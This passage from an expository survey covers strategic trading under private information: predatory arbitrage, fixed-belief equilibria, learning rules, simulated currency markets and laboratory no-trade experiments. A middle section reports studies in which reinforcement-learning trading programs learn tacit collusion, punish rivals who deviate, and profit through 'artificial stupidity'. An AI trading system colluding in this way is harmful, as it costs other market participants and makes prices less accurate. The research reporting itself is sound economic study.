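In the position-building game, the firms' private information is about their targets, not the share's value. Choi, Larsen and Seppi (2019) combine long-lived private information about value with the need to rebalance a portfolio, in a version of Kyle's market with two strategic investors. *Dynamic Trading* builds on a 1999 model by Dimitri Vayanos, in which fully rational traders have private reasons to buy or sell and reveal them by how fast they trade. They trade inefficiently slowly because each trade moves the price.

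In *Strategic Execution in the Presence of an Uninformed Arbitrageur*, Moallemi, Park and Van Roy (2008) study a seller who has to dispose of a holding within T periods while an arbitrageur, a firm with no trading target of its own, tries to profit by selling short ahead of the seller. In earlier models of such predatory trading, the arbitrageur knows the size of the holding. Here it knows only a probability distribution for the size and has to learn more from prices.

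In each period,

price change = λ × (seller's order + arbitrageur's order) + random movement

All price impact is permanent, and λ is a given number, as in the position-building game. The random movement can represent noise traders, whose net order in one period has standard deviation σ_z. The arbitrageur's initial uncertainty about the holding has standard deviation σ_0. Moallemi and colleagues call the ratio σ_0/σ_z the relative volume, and it determines how both sides behave for a given number of periods.

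#### How the arbitrageur updates

After each price change, the arbitrageur subtracts the effect of its own order and divides by λ. This leaves the seller's order plus noise. If it expects the seller to sell a fraction a of the holding, it attributes a share

w = a²σ_0²/(a²σ_0² + σ_z²)

of any selling it sees to the seller, and the rest to noise. This assumes that it started with no idea whether the firm would buy or sell, so its first estimate of the holding was zero.

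Suppose σ_0 is 90,000 shares, σ_z is 30,000 shares, and the arbitrageur expects equal sales in each of three periods. Then a is one third and w is one half. A seller with 90,000 shares sells 30,000 in period 1. On average, the arbitrageur attributes 15,000 of them to the seller and infers an initial holding of 45,000. The arbitrageur therefore concludes that the seller has 30,000 shares left, when the seller actually has 60,000.

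If the seller sells only 15,000 shares in period 1, the arbitrageur's average estimate of what remains drops to 15,000, although 75,000 shares are left. The arbitrageur then sells 5,000 short instead of 10,000, which gives the seller a reason to hide how much it has left. But it must later sell the shares it holds back in larger blocks, which push the price down further.

#### What hiding costs

The seller can avoid revealing useful information by trading only in the last two periods. By then the arbitrageur has to close its own position, so its best orders don't depend on its beliefs. The table gives the seller's average cost in the three-period example, where selling everything at once costs 100. The arbitrageur knows which plan the seller follows but not the size of the seller's holding.

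| Relative volume | Equal sales in all three periods | Equal sales in the last two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.8 | 75 |
| 3 | 72.2 | 75 |
| 10 | 76.9 | 75 |

Without an arbitrageur, selling equal amounts in all three periods would cost 66.7. With an arbitrageur watching, spreading the sales is still cheaper when noise hides the seller well, but waiting is cheaper once relative volume exceeds about 5.2.

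The arbitrageur earns less than the seller loses. If the arbitrageur can read the seller's first order perfectly, equal sales cost the seller 11.1 more than they would without the arbitrageur, who earns only 3.7. The other 7.4 goes to the rest of the market, which buys from the seller at lower prices. Moallemi and colleagues also find such a spill-over in equilibrium, and it is largest when relative volume is high.

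#### Computing the equilibrium

With more periods, the seller can do better than either fixed plan by adjusting its orders as the price moves. Moallemi and colleagues look for equilibria in which the seller's order is a linear function of its remaining shares, the arbitrageur's position and the arbitrageur's estimate. The arbitrageur's order is a linear function of its own position and estimate. If the arbitrageur's beliefs start out normally distributed, they stay normal after every price change, so an estimate and a standard deviation describe them completely.

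The difficulty is that each side has to be solved in a different direction. The best orders come from working backwards from the last period, as in the dynamic programming described earlier. The arbitrageur's uncertainty develops forwards, and depends on the orders. The algorithm alternates between the two:

1. Start by guessing that the seller makes equal sales.
2. Calculate forwards how the arbitrageur's uncertainty would shrink under that guess.
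3. Work backwards from the last period, finding orders for both sides that are best replies to each other, given those uncertainties.
4. Calculate the uncertainties that the new orders would produce. If they match those in step 2, stop. If not, mix the new orders into the guess and repeat.

For 20 periods, the result is a list of 95 numbers. It depends on the market only through relative volume, so one calculation applies to every market with the same ratio. Moallemi and colleagues do not prove that an equilibrium of this kind always exists or that it is unique.

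#### The computed savings

On the same scale, equal sales over 20 periods cost 52.5 when there is no arbitrageur. When relative volume is low, the equilibrium plan is close to equal sales and costs about the same. When relative volume is high, the seller delays almost all sales until the end, and its cost approaches 75. Equal sales then do up to twice as badly as the equilibrium plan, and the gap widens with more periods.

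A fairer benchmark is the best plan that sells at a constant rate over some number of final periods. It captures much of the benefit of hiding, but the equilibrium plan still does close to 20 per cent better in the middle range of relative volume. Moallemi and colleagues note that practitioners consider improvements as small as 0.01 per cent significant.

The rest of the advantage comes from reacting to random price movements, which a schedule fixed in advance cannot do. If these movements have misled the arbitrageur into thinking that the holding is small, the seller slows down to exploit the mistake. If the arbitrageur's estimate has become accurate, the seller speeds up before the arbitrageur can act on it.

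These savings are computed under assumptions that favour the seller. The seller knows the arbitrageur's position and beliefs at every moment, and the arbitrageur cannot mislead the seller by departing from the expected strategy. Both know when the selling will start and end, and there is only one arbitrageur. Moallemi and colleagues say a more realistic model should change each of these assumptions.

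### Keeping beliefs fixed

*Dealing with information-uncertainty* (Herzing, 2026) models two firms that trade in continuous time with permanent and temporary price impact. Each firm assigns fixed probabilities to the amounts the other may have to trade, so neither learns from price movements.

Herzing defends the assumption that firms don't update their beliefs by arguing that the game may be too short for learning, or that people may cling to their first opinions. Herzing also argues that updating creates theoretical problems. If a firm doesn't know how its rival updates, it needs beliefs about that too, which brings back the chain of beliefs about beliefs. If it does know, it can choose orders that distort the rival's conclusions, so the rival has to doubt whether it should learn from prices at all.

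A perfect Bayesian equilibrium solves the second problem by requiring the learner to allow for the distortion. The chain of beliefs can sometimes be avoided too. Vives explains that in Foster and Viswanathan's model, each firm can summarise the whole past in a single statistic, so it doesn't need to track its rivals' forecasts of forecasts. This simplification depends on normal distributions and linear strategies, and Moallemi and colleagues also had to assume that the seller knows everything. Fixed beliefs allow an explicit formula without giving either side this advantage.

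#### Expected targets and an even top-up

In Herzing's equilibrium, each firm calculates the plan it would follow if every firm's target were commonly known to be the one the other firms expect. It then adds the difference between its actual target and the expected one, spread evenly over the trading period.

The earlier hidden-target example has the same structure. A firm with the average target would first buy 58.3 shares, and each type of firm 2 buys more or less than that by half of the difference between its own target and the average.

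#### When ignorance helps

Herzing proves that a firm's own uncertainty can raise or lower its cost. In the two-period game, suppose firm 1 wants 100 shares and firm 2 wants none. If firm 1 knows this, it pays 21,389. If it wrongly expects firm 2 to want 50 on average, and firm 2 knows about the mistake, firm 1 buys 50 shares in the first period instead of 41.7. Firm 2 then has less to gain from buying ahead of it, and firm 1 pays 21,250. The mistake works like a commitment to buy early. But if firm 1 expects firm 2 to want 200, it pays 22,500.

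In what Herzing calls pure rumours, neither firm has to trade, and the misinformed firm always loses while the informed one always gains. In the two-period game, suppose firm 1 believes a rumour that firm 2 wants 300 shares. Firm 1 buys 50 in period 1, hoping to resell them. Firm 2 sells 25 short to it at the raised price and buys them back in period 2. Firm 1 loses 5,000 and firm 2 earns 2,500.

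In Herzing's formulas, the misinformed firm also loses twice what its rival gains. Both amounts grow with the square of the rumoured quantity, so firm 1 would lose 20,000 from a rumour of 600 shares.

### When a plan fixed in advance is close enough

Learning changes the timing of trades. In the hidden-target example, the large buyer could trade early because firm 1 couldn't react. Against a rival that watches the price and can change its orders, early trades reveal the firm's private information, and in the model of Moallemi and colleagues a large seller delays most of its trading. Learning also makes the best orders depend on random price movements, so no schedule fixed in advance is fully optimal.

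How much this matters depends on how much a rival can learn. If a firm with a hidden target trades equal amounts in T periods, its rival's uncertainty about that target, measured as a variance, ends at

1/(1 + σ_0²/(Tσ_z²))

of its starting value. Here √T × σ_z is the typical size of the noise traders' net order over the whole trading period. The rival learns little if its uncertainty about the target is small by comparison. Over 20 periods, a relative volume of 1 reduces the standard deviation of its estimate by only about 2 per cent. A relative volume of 10 reduces it by 59 per cent.

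Fixed beliefs are therefore a fair approximation for a modest order in a busy stock, where Moallemi and colleagues find that the seller can ignore the arbitrageur. They also cause little error when a rival learns something but has no time to use it, as in the two-period game. They are a poor approximation for a large order in a thinly traded stock.

The fixed price formula is a separate approximation that suits Kyle's model with one informed firm and continuous trading, because λ is constant there. It is less accurate when informed firms compete. In the two-auction example, λ falls by 10 per cent between the auctions with one informed firm and by 37 per cent with two that have the same information. A firm that assumed constant price impact would then expect its later purchases to move the price more than they do.

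## Simulated firms that learn without a common prior

Every equilibrium so far assumes that firms know the odds of facing each type of rival. Firms that trade against one another week after week may not need to know these odds, because each can adjust its plans based on what the last round of trading cost. Hossain and colleagues give a rule for these adjustments and prove that firms can come close to the Bayesian equilibrium if they all follow it. In some other simulations, firms that learn by trial and error end up paying less than they would in the competitive equilibrium.

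The model of Hossain and colleagues still has a prior. In every round, a lottery draws the firms' types and the strength of price impact with the same odds, which no firm knows. Gul objected that a prior has no clear meaning if there was never a stage at which anyone held it. In this model the prior has a clear meaning, because the odds are frequencies over many rounds. The approach therefore suits firms that meet often under similar conditions, but not a one-off event.

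### Working out rivals' orders from prices

Each round is one trading session, such as a morning. A firm chooses a schedule for each of its possible types, learns its type, and follows the matching schedule to the end. Afterwards it sees the price in every period of the session and receives estimates of α and β, the strengths of permanent and temporary impact. It never sees another firm's orders, type or costs.

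Prices are enough to recover the total. Under the price rule, the change in price from one period to the next equals (α + β)D_t − βD_{t−1}, where D_t is the net amount that everyone bought in period t. Rearranging gives

D_t = (p_t − p_{t−1} + βD_{t−1})/(α + β), with D_0 = 0

The firm calculates total purchases for each period in order and subtracts its own. In the two-period example, with α = 2 and β = 1, two firms that each want 100 shares buy 58.3 each in period 1, and the prices are 350 and 483.3 above p_0. The totals are 350/3 = 116.7 shares and (133.3 + 116.7)/3 = 83.3 shares, so each firm can infer that its rival bought 58.3 shares and then 41.7. If a firm estimated β as 2 instead of 1, it would infer that its rival bought only 29.2 shares in period 1.

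### Changing the plan in small steps

The firm then calculates what one more share would have cost it in each period, including the effect on the price of its other shares. If both firms split their 100 shares evenly, one more share would have cost 550 above p_0 in period 1 and 650 in period 2. These two numbers form the slope of the firm's cost, g. The firm's next plan is the permitted plan that minimises

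g · (new plan − old plan) + (η/2) × (distance between the plans)²

The first term multiplies the change in each period's purchase by that period's slope and sums the results, so it favours moving shares to cheaper periods. The second term penalises large changes, and a higher η means smaller steps. With η = 10, each firm's period 1 purchase rises from 50 to 55, then 57, then 57.8, approaching the equilibrium of 58.3.

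The same steps work when the rival's target is hidden. In the earlier example, where firm 2 is equally likely to want 0 or 200 shares, firm 1 buys 58.3 shares in period 1 in equilibrium. Buying one more share in period 1 instead of period 2 would have raised firm 1's cost by 100 in rounds when firm 2 wants 0 shares and lowered it by 100 in rounds when firm 2 wants 200. These differences cancel out over many rounds, so firm 1 can settle at the equilibrium purchase without learning the odds.

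But if η stayed at 10, firm 1 would keep moving five shares one way or the other after every round. So Hossain and colleagues make η grow roughly in line with the number of rounds played, which gives each new round less effect. The exact value also depends on random draws. This method comes from earlier work by Michael Jordan, Tianyi Lin and Zhengyuan Zhou, and with it the firm doesn't need to know how sharply its costs curve.

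### Grouping similar types

In each round, a firm learns mainly about the type it had in that round. If a firm's target can be any number, the firm may never have exactly the same type twice. Hossain and colleagues therefore divide the possible types into groups and give every type in a group the same schedule. Each type is within 1/log R of its group's representative, where R is the total number of rounds. They also assume that the schedules of two types differ by at most a constant L times the distance between the types.

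With 500 rounds, the permitted distance is 0.16. Four groups are enough if one number between 0 and 1 describes a type, but the firm needs about a million if it takes ten such numbers, and most of those groups would never come up in 500 rounds. Hossain and colleagues say the method is most practical when types have few features.

### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem covers the strategies that firms use in the final round, provided that all of them follow the rule. It says that no firm could then lower its expected cost by more than ε by changing its strategy. On average, ε is at most a constant times

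L/log R + (log R)^((m+3)/2)/√R + (Δ_α + Δ_β)(1 − 1/R)(log R)²

Here m is the number of features that describe a type, and Δ_α and Δ_β limit the average errors in the estimates of α and β. The constant depends on factors including the number of firms and periods, the size of trades and the strength of impact.

The first term comes from grouping types and shrinks slowly. Halving it requires squaring the number of rounds, for example from 500 to 250,000. The second term comes from learning from a limited number of random rounds. For types with one feature, it falls by a factor of nine between 500 rounds and a million.

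The last term is an upper limit on the error that remains when firms misestimate price impact. If their estimates stay equally inaccurate, this limit grows about fivefold between 500 rounds and a million, because every step uses a slightly wrong slope. The strategies need not get worse as the limit grows, but the theorem guarantees convergence to the Bayesian equilibrium only if the firms learn the true α and β after each round, or if their estimates improve fast enough.

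The guarantee for the final round is stronger than the one in Kearns and Shi's simulations, where only the record of play as a whole approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. Hossain and colleagues add that even if its rivals behave arbitrarily, a firm following the rule does about as well over time as it could have done with the best single strategy in hindsight. They omit the proof, which they describe as nearly identical.

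### A simulated currency market

To test the rule, Hossain and colleagues built a game from public quotes for the Canadian dollar against the US dollar. The quotes came from Dukascopy, a Swiss financial firm, and covered a three-hour window on Tuesday mornings from 2 September to 4 November 2025. They estimated three things:

- For α, they measured how far the midpoint between the buying and selling quotes moved after an imbalance between the volumes on offer at each. The result was 4.65 × 10⁻⁷ per unit of volume.
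- For β, they measured how much the gap between the two quotes widened after an imbalance in either direction. The result was 3.25 × 10⁻⁶, about seven times α.
- For the orders of a non-strategic trader, they used the average imbalance at each time of day.

Two firms trade in this market, and each has three equally likely types. A firm's type sets a limit on its final position and the value it places on each unit. These values range from 1.400 to 1.410 for firm 1 and from 1.415 to 1.425 for firm 2, and the starting price is 1.395. The firms have no fixed target, so each decides how much to buy as well as when.

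When β is near its estimated value, both firms first sell to the non-strategic trader, whose demand is strong early on. They switch to buying as that demand weakens and finish close to their upper limits. When β is ten times higher, this reversal costs too much, so both firms instead buy steadily, in proportion to the non-strategic trader's orders.

After 500 rounds of learning, the firms' schedules almost coincided with the equilibrium schedules for every type. The average squared difference between the two fell close to zero much faster than the theorem requires. Hossain and colleagues separately varied α and β within their 95 per cent confidence intervals, which changed the positions by at most 1 per cent of their final size.

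The simulation leaves out most of what makes learning hard in a real market. Hossain and colleagues made up the types, and because all nine combinations are equally likely, a firm can't infer anything about its rival's type from its own. Public quotes show offers to trade, not completed trades, so the estimates of price impact are indirect and very noisy. The learners also saw the true α and β of the simulated market in each round. The experiment therefore confirms that the rule works when the last error term is zero, but doesn't show how much errors in estimating price impact would hurt the learners' results.

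### Firms that follow the market's volume

Many real firms don't calculate an equilibrium. A common method, VWAP (volume-weighted average price), is to trade in proportion to the market's usual volume at each time of day. If time is measured by that usual volume instead of by the clock, this means trading at a constant rate.

Hossain and colleagues simulate five firms that want 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30 units and know one another's targets. They compare all five trading strategically with a case where the firms that want 20 and 25 follow VWAP and the other three respond. Switching to VWAP makes those two firms pay more and the other three pay less. Both effects almost disappear when temporary impact is strong, because every firm then spreads out its orders anyway. *Learning to Acquire Resources in Competition*, an earlier draft by Hossain, Shi and colleagues, gives a similar example with weak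 temporary impact. Strategic firms all buy the same large block at the start and make a second block trade at the end to reach their final positions.

The firms' total cost is almost always lower when some of them follow VWAP than when all are strategic. The two-period example shows why. A firm that splits its 100 shares evenly pays 694 more than in equilibrium, but a rival that plays its best response pays 1,181 less, because the firms trade fewer shares in the cheap first period.

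### Two programs that sell the same stock

The firms in these simulations know the form of the price rule and can calculate what a different plan would have cost. A reinforcement learning program lacks this knowledge. It tries trades, records the reward from each, and gradually favours those with the highest rewards.

In *Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game*, Lillo and Macrì (2024) trained two such programs to sell 100 shares each over ten periods, at a starting price of $10. Each program's inputs were the time, the current price and its number of unsold shares. In the Nash equilibrium, both sell faster at the start, as in the position-building game. Their combined trading cost would be lowest if both sold at an even pace.

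Lillo and Macrì trained 20 pairs of programs at each of three levels of random price movement. A typical random movement in one period was as large as the permanent impact of one share at the middle level and of ten shares at the highest. At the lowest level, where prices hardly moved at random, most pairs ended up between the equilibrium and the even pace, so both programs paid less than in equilibrium. This happened in roughly half of the pairs at the two higher levels. In most of the others, one program sold faster and paid less at the expense of the other.

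When only one program learned and the other always followed the equilibrium schedule, the learner found the equilibrium schedule too, so the lower costs appeared only when both were learning. Lillo and Macrì decline to call this collusion because they use the economist Joseph Harrington's definition, which requires firms to reward cooperation and punish departures from it, and they had not tested for punishment.

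#### What the programs can remember

Koulouris and Campajola (2026), in *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution*, ran a similar game and varied what the programs could use. Selling at an even pace costs each firm $13.00 on $1,000 of stock, compared with about $13.66 under their competitive benchmark, so cooperation can cut the cost by at most about 5 per cent.

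Koulouris and Campajola started with programs that chose a whole schedule in advance, like the firms of Hossain and colleagues. These reliably learned the competitive schedule. They then tested programs that could change their orders during the sale, based only on the current price, the time and their own remaining shares. These programs also stayed near the competitive benchmark, and the price had little effect on their orders. Redesigning the programs to give the price more influence made little difference to the costs.

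With access to the earlier prices in the same sale and their own earlier trades, both programs now paid less than the benchmark in most runs, though more than they would have by trading at an even pace. Training them for 60,000 practice sales instead of 10,000 didn't close the remaining gap.

Koulouris and Campajola explain that different sequences of orders can lead to the same current price. The price history shows how the price got there, which reveals something about the rival's selling. If there is no random price movement, a program that has seen all the prices and knows its own trades has the information that Hossain and colleagues' firms use to reconstruct total demand, but has it while there is still time to react.

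This doesn't explain the results of Lillo and Macrì, whose programs had no such history. Koulouris and Campajola changed that earlier design in three ways at once, so comparing the two studies can't show which change mattered. Their programs traded at the same moment instead of taking turns in random order, and didn't start by experimenting around the even pace. Each program's temporary impact also affected the other's price. The starting point is a less likely cause, because in a check by Lillo and Macrì, programs that began by experimenting around the equilibrium still drifted towards an even pace.

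The choice of benchmark can also make learners look cooperative. When each order's temporary impact affects only the firm that places it, the competitive schedule sells even earlier than when that impact is shared. In this setting, Koulouris and Campajola's programs with fixed schedules stayed close to the competitive schedule for shared temporary impact, so they paid less than the benchmark although they had no way to react to each other.

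#### Punishing a rival

In a second study, *Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes*, Koulouris and Campajola (2026) looked for the punishment that Harrington's definition requires. They trained ten new pairs of programs with access to the history of the sale. All ten pairs paid less than firms would in an equilibrium where they can react to prices as they trade.

In the first stage of the test, they trained a new program against a rival that always followed the pairs' average schedule. The new program found a cheaper schedule, so the pairs were not in a Nash equilibrium of fixed schedules. In the second stage, they returned to the original pairs and forced one program to begin with the new program's first trade, then let it trade freely.

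The other program could see the effect on the price from period 2 onwards. It sold more in periods 2 to 5 and less later, which lowered the price while its rival still had shares to sell. In all 10,000 test cases, this cost the rival more than the rival had gained from the forced trade. The punishing program's own costs were about the same as under its usual schedule. Similar schedules would have cost it less and hurt its rival less, but it had not learned them.

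This is good evidence of punishment in this game, but the game's conditions unusually favour it. Prices had almost no random movement, so any change in the rival's orders was visible at once. The extra selling was also small, well under one share per period. In a market as noisy as Lillo and Macrì's middle case, a program could easily miss a small departure or punish one that never happened. Koulouris and Campajola list stronger price noise and more firms as questions for further work.

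### Programs with inside information

In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) study simulated firms that know what an asset is worth. They repeat a version of Kyle's market many times with several of these firms, and add investors whose demand depends on the price but not on information about the asset's value. Each firm uses Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of how well each trade pays in each situation. The firm remembers only the previous period's price and asset value. The firms earn more than they would in competition because they trade less on their information, which also makes prices less accurate.

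When there is little noise trading and prices track value loosely, the firms learn a price-trigger strategy. Each trades cautiously as long as the price stays near the level that cautious trading would produce. If the price moves far from that level, they all trade aggressively for a while, which lowers everyone's profit. Dou and colleagues prove that even fully rational firms can't sustain this arrangement when noise trading is heavy or prices are very efficient. Prices must be informative enough to reveal when a firm breaks from cautious trading, but the firms' own trades must move prices little enough to leave a profit.

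In those other markets, the programs still earn more than they would under competition, because of a flaw in how they learn. A strategy that reacts strongly to information has more variable profits, since noise traders' orders sometimes help and sometimes hurt. After some bad luck, a program's estimate of the strategy falls too low and the program stops using it, so the estimate is never corrected. Estimates that are too high do get corrected, because the program keeps using the strategy and sees further results. Cautious strategies are therefore more likely to survive. Dou and colleagues call this collusion through "artificial stupidity".

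Less noise trading helps firms that collude through a price trigger but hurts firms that collude through the learning flaw. The flaw is also stronger when the programs give more weight to recent results.

All the firms in these simulations run the same algorithm with the same settings. Dou and colleagues find that this uniformity helps both kinds of collusion but is not essential. They suggest that a better algorithm could correct the learning flaw, but that a firm might not want one if its rivals would then upgrade too and remove everyone's profit. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) describes a related risk. Markets can work well even when traders are naive, as long as their mistakes are independent, but programs trained on similar data may all make the same mistakes.

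### Why the results differ

The table compares the designs. In each case, "competitive" refers to the equilibrium that the researchers used as their benchmark.

| Simulation | What a firm's orders can depend on | What changes between rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Its own type | Types and price impact | Close to the Bayesian equilibrium |
| Koulouris and Campajola, schedule fixed in advance | Nothing | Almost nothing | Competitive, if temporary impact is shared |
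| Koulouris and Campajola, no memory | Current price, time, own shares left | Almost nothing | Close to competitive |
| Koulouris and Campajola, with memory | The same, plus earlier prices and own trades | Almost nothing | Usually cheaper for both than competition |
| Lillo and Macrì | Current price, time, own shares left | Random price movements | Often cheaper for both than competition |
| Dou and colleagues | Asset value, and last period's price and value | Asset value and noise trading | More profitable than competition |

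The clearest difference is whether a firm can respond to what its rival has just done. In the simulation of Hossain and colleagues, a firm that cheated on a cooperative arrangement would face no punishment in the same round, because every schedule is already fixed. It would face none in the next round either, because each firm's rule takes its rivals' orders as given and moves towards the schedule that costs the firm least. So nothing keeps the firms away from the equilibrium. Programs with memory can make their later orders depend on their rival's earlier ones, which gives the rival a reason not to cheat.

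The second difference is what a firm can learn about trades it didn't make. Hossain and colleagues' firms know the price rule, so after each round they can work out how a slightly different plan would have changed their cost. Bad luck in one round can push a plan in the wrong direction, but the firm keeps checking the alternatives. Q-learning firms learn only from the trades they make, so they can permanently abandon a strategy after bad luck. This is also why Dou and colleagues find higher profits even where price triggers cannot work.

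Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their firms cannot react during a round, and suggest approximating such reactions by splitting the trading period into many shorter rounds, each with its own game. But a firm that has bought most of its target in one short round needs less in the next, so its type would depend on its earlier trades. The theorem would then no longer apply directly, because it assumes that the lottery draws types afresh with the same odds each time.

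The simulations with memory leave out hidden targets. In Koulouris and Campajola's game, both programs always start with 100 shares, so an unusually large early sale must be a departure from the rival's usual schedule. If targets varied from round to round, the same sale could come from a firm that had more to sell, and retaliation would sometimes punish a firm that had not deviated. Heavy noise trading similarly makes a price trigger unworkable in the model of Dou and colleagues.

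## Laboratory experiments on trading with private information

The simulated firms adjusted their orders over hundreds or thousands of rounds without reasoning about what their rivals knew. Bayesian equilibrium assumes this reasoning, and laboratory experiments can test whether people do it. The experimenter assigns the private information and can tell everyone the probabilities, which creates the common prior that real firms lack.

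### A bet that nobody should accept

Sonsino, Erev and Gilat designed a betting game to test the no-trade theorem. One version has four equally likely states. If both players bet, they receive these points:

| State | Player 1 receives | Player 2 receives |
|---|---|---|
| A | 67 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 63 |
| C | 55 | 15 |
| D | 19 | 51 |

If either refuses, each gets 36 on average. Player 1 learns only whether the state is one of A and B or one of C and D. Player 2 can recognise A and D but cannot tell B from C. The argument against betting runs through the players' types in turn:

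1. In state A, player 2 knows that betting pays only 3, so he refuses.
2. If player 1 knows that the state is A or B, she will find a partner only in B, where she gets 7. She refuses.
3. If player 2 knows that the state is B or C, he will find a partner only in C, where he gets 15. He refuses.
4. If player 1 knows that the state is C or D, she will find a partner only in D, where she gets 19. She refuses.

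Player 2 would still bet in D, but nobody takes the other side.

In 2004, 74 students at two Californian universities played this version for 25 rounds at one cent a point. As player 2, they bet 5.5 per cent of the time in A and 96.7 per cent of the time in D, so nearly all of them understood their own payoffs. In B or C, which call for two further steps of reasoning, they bet about 45 per cent of the time. Betting declined only slowly over the rounds. Ylva Søvik ran another version with higher stakes than the original and saw much less betting. *No-Trade in the Laboratory* (Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues, 2008) describes her results as consistent with two to four steps of reasoning.

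### Sellers who ask too little

In a market, traders also have to choose a price. Carrillo and Palfrey (2007), in *No Trade*, studied this with 86 Princeton students over 20 paid rounds. In each round, the computer formed new pairs and made one student in each pair the seller of an asset. Each student privately saw a number drawn at random from 0 to 100. The asset was worth the same to both students, and depending on the session, its value was the average, the minimum or the maximum of their two numbers. In the price version, the seller named a price and the buyer accepted or refused. In the auction version, both named a price at the same time, and they traded at the seller's price if the buyer's was at least as high.

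The equilibrium prediction is no trade, whatever the students' attitudes to risk. The two numbers together determine the value exactly, so one side's gain is always the other's loss. Sellers can also avoid losses. Under the average rule, a seller who sees 40 knows that the asset is worth at most 70, so she cannot lose by asking 70.

| Value of the asset | Version | Share of pairs that traded | Share when the buyer's number was higher | Seller's average gain per trade |
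|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | price | 31.9% | 57.6% | −4.6 |
| Average | auction | 26.7% | 50.0% | −4.2 |
| Minimum | price | 24.2% | 32.8% | −5.4 |
| Minimum | auction | 16.7% | 32.1% | 7.7 |
| Maximum | price | 30.8% | 53.6% | −7.8 |
| Maximum | auction | 21.7% | 32.8% | −12.8 |

The published version of the paper, *No trade* (Carrillo and Palfrey, 2011), gives a somewhat higher range for the share of trades, 19 to 35 per cent.

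Sellers asked less than the safe price about 70 per cent of the time. If every buyer had accepted, these prices would have earned sellers between 8 and 19 points a round. But buyers accepted mostly when their own numbers were high, which is when the asset was worth most. Students played both roles and learned their partner's number after every round, yet their behaviour hardly changed. In 12 tests comparing the first ten rounds with the last ten, Carrillo and Palfrey found only three significant differences.

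### Cursed equilibrium

Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin proposed an explanation for such mistakes in 2005. In a fully cursed equilibrium, each player correctly predicts how often a rival will take each action, but believes that the action is unrelated to what the rival knows. In a partially cursed equilibrium, each player puts a weight between 0 and 1 on this mistaken belief and the rest on the truth. A weight of 0 gives the ordinary Bayesian equilibrium.

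Two fully cursed firms would make the trade that the no-trade theorem rules out. In the earlier example of a share and two private forecasts, they would trade at 150 because neither asks why the other is willing to trade.

Carrillo and Palfrey worked out what fully cursed students would do in the price version. Under the average rule, a buyer who sees b expects the seller's number to be 50 whatever the price, and so pays anything up to 25 + b/2. A seller who sees s values the asset at 25 + s/2. The seller correctly expects a buyer to accept price p with probability (150 − 2p)/100, and chooses p to maximise

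(150 − 2p)/100 × p + (2p − 50)/100 × (25 + s/2)

Suppose a seller and a buyer each privately see a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 100, and the asset is worth the average of the two numbers. If both ignore what the other's willingness to trade reveals, a seller who sees s asks p = 50 + s/4 to maximize the profit they expect. A seller who sees 40 therefore asks 60 and expects to gain 15 on each sale. But only buyers who see more than 70 accept. Their numbers average 85, so the asset they buy is worth 62.5 on average, and the seller loses an average of 2.5 per sale.

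The theory describes the buyers well. Under the average rule, the straight line that best separates accepted from rejected prices is 22.8 + 0.55b, very close to the cursed limit. It is less accurate about the rest of the price version:

- Overall trade should be 28.9 per cent under the minimum rule, 25.0 under the average rule and 20.7 under the maximum rule. The sizes are about right, but students traded least under the minimum rule, where the theory predicts most trade.
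- Cursed students should never trade when the buyer's number is lower than the seller's. The actual students did so in 11 to 15 per cent of such pairs.
- Cursed sellers should lose money only under the maximum rule. The actual sellers lost under all three.

Full cursedness also doesn't explain why students traded less in the auction. A buyer pays the seller's price in both versions, so a fully cursed buyer should have the same limit in both. Under the average rule, that limit is 50 for a typical buyer, but bids in the auction averaged 41.6.

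### Learning from losses

Angrisani and colleagues ran more rounds and added a comparison group with a real reason to trade. They recruited 280 students at University College London for seven versions of a market, with eight students in each session. An asset was worth up to 100 pence, the sum of two clues and random noise. The students were not told this formula. They first spent 30 rounds predicting the value from the clues and were paid for accuracy.

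In the 30 trading rounds that followed, four students saw one clue and four saw the other. Each set a price for buying and a higher price for selling, and could trade with all four students on the other side. In some versions, each side of a trade received an extra 5 pence, so both could gain. The noise was at most 3 pence either way in the low-noise versions and at most 20 in the high-noise versions, where the clues contained less private information.

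| Version | Pairs that traded, rounds 1–5 | Pairs that traded, rounds 26–30 |
|---|---|---|
| Low noise, no gains from trade | 30.0% | 7.3% |
| Low noise, 5p for each side | 35.0% | 30.7% |
| High noise, no gains from trade | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| High noise, 5p for each side | 25.7% | 19.5% |
| High noise, no gains, everyone sees both clues | 12.5% | 10.7% |
| High noise, no gains, one side sees both clues | 23.5% | 11.5% |

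At the start, students traded about as much when there were no gains from trade as when there were, so they learned the equilibrium by losing money rather than by reasoning. Students who lost money set their buying and selling prices further apart, and in the low-noise version without gains from trade the average gap grew from 24 to 39 pence. Learning was slower with high noise, perhaps because students could blame a loss on bad luck.

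When everyone saw both clues, nobody had private information, but about one pair in ten still traded at the end. Angrisani and colleagues suggest boredom, errors and disagreement about how the clues relate to the value as causes. Zero trade is therefore too strict a standard for the other versions. Cursed equilibrium cannot explain these trades because it concerns only mistakes about what others know.

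The versions with gains from trade suggest that the students learned caution more than how to reason about rivals. In the equilibria with the most trade, 14 per cent of pairs trade when noise is low and 62 per cent when it is high. Trade is rarer with low noise because the private clues differ more, so each side has more to fear from the other. But over the last 15 rounds, the students traded more often when noise was low (about 33 per cent of pairs) than when it was high (about 22 per cent).

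The longer experiment may also explain part of the difference from Carrillo and Palfrey. In the low-noise version without gains, trade fell from 26 per cent in the first ten rounds to 19 per cent in the next ten and 11 per cent in the last ten. In Carrillo and Palfrey's most similar version, it fell from 31.7 to 21.7 per cent between their two sets of ten rounds, but their other versions show no consistent trend.

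### Reading rivals' costs from a price

Traders can make the same mistake with a price as with a partner's offer. Bayona, Brandts and Vives (2020), in *Information Frictions and Market Power*, tested this with students at the University of Valencia, 144 of them in the two main versions of the experiment. In each of 25 rounds, the computer reshuffled the students into groups of three sellers, who competed to supply a fixed quantity. Each seller received a private, inexact estimate of its own cost, then submitted a supply schedule stating how much it would sell at each price. The sellers' costs were independent in one version and had a correlation of 0.6 in the other.

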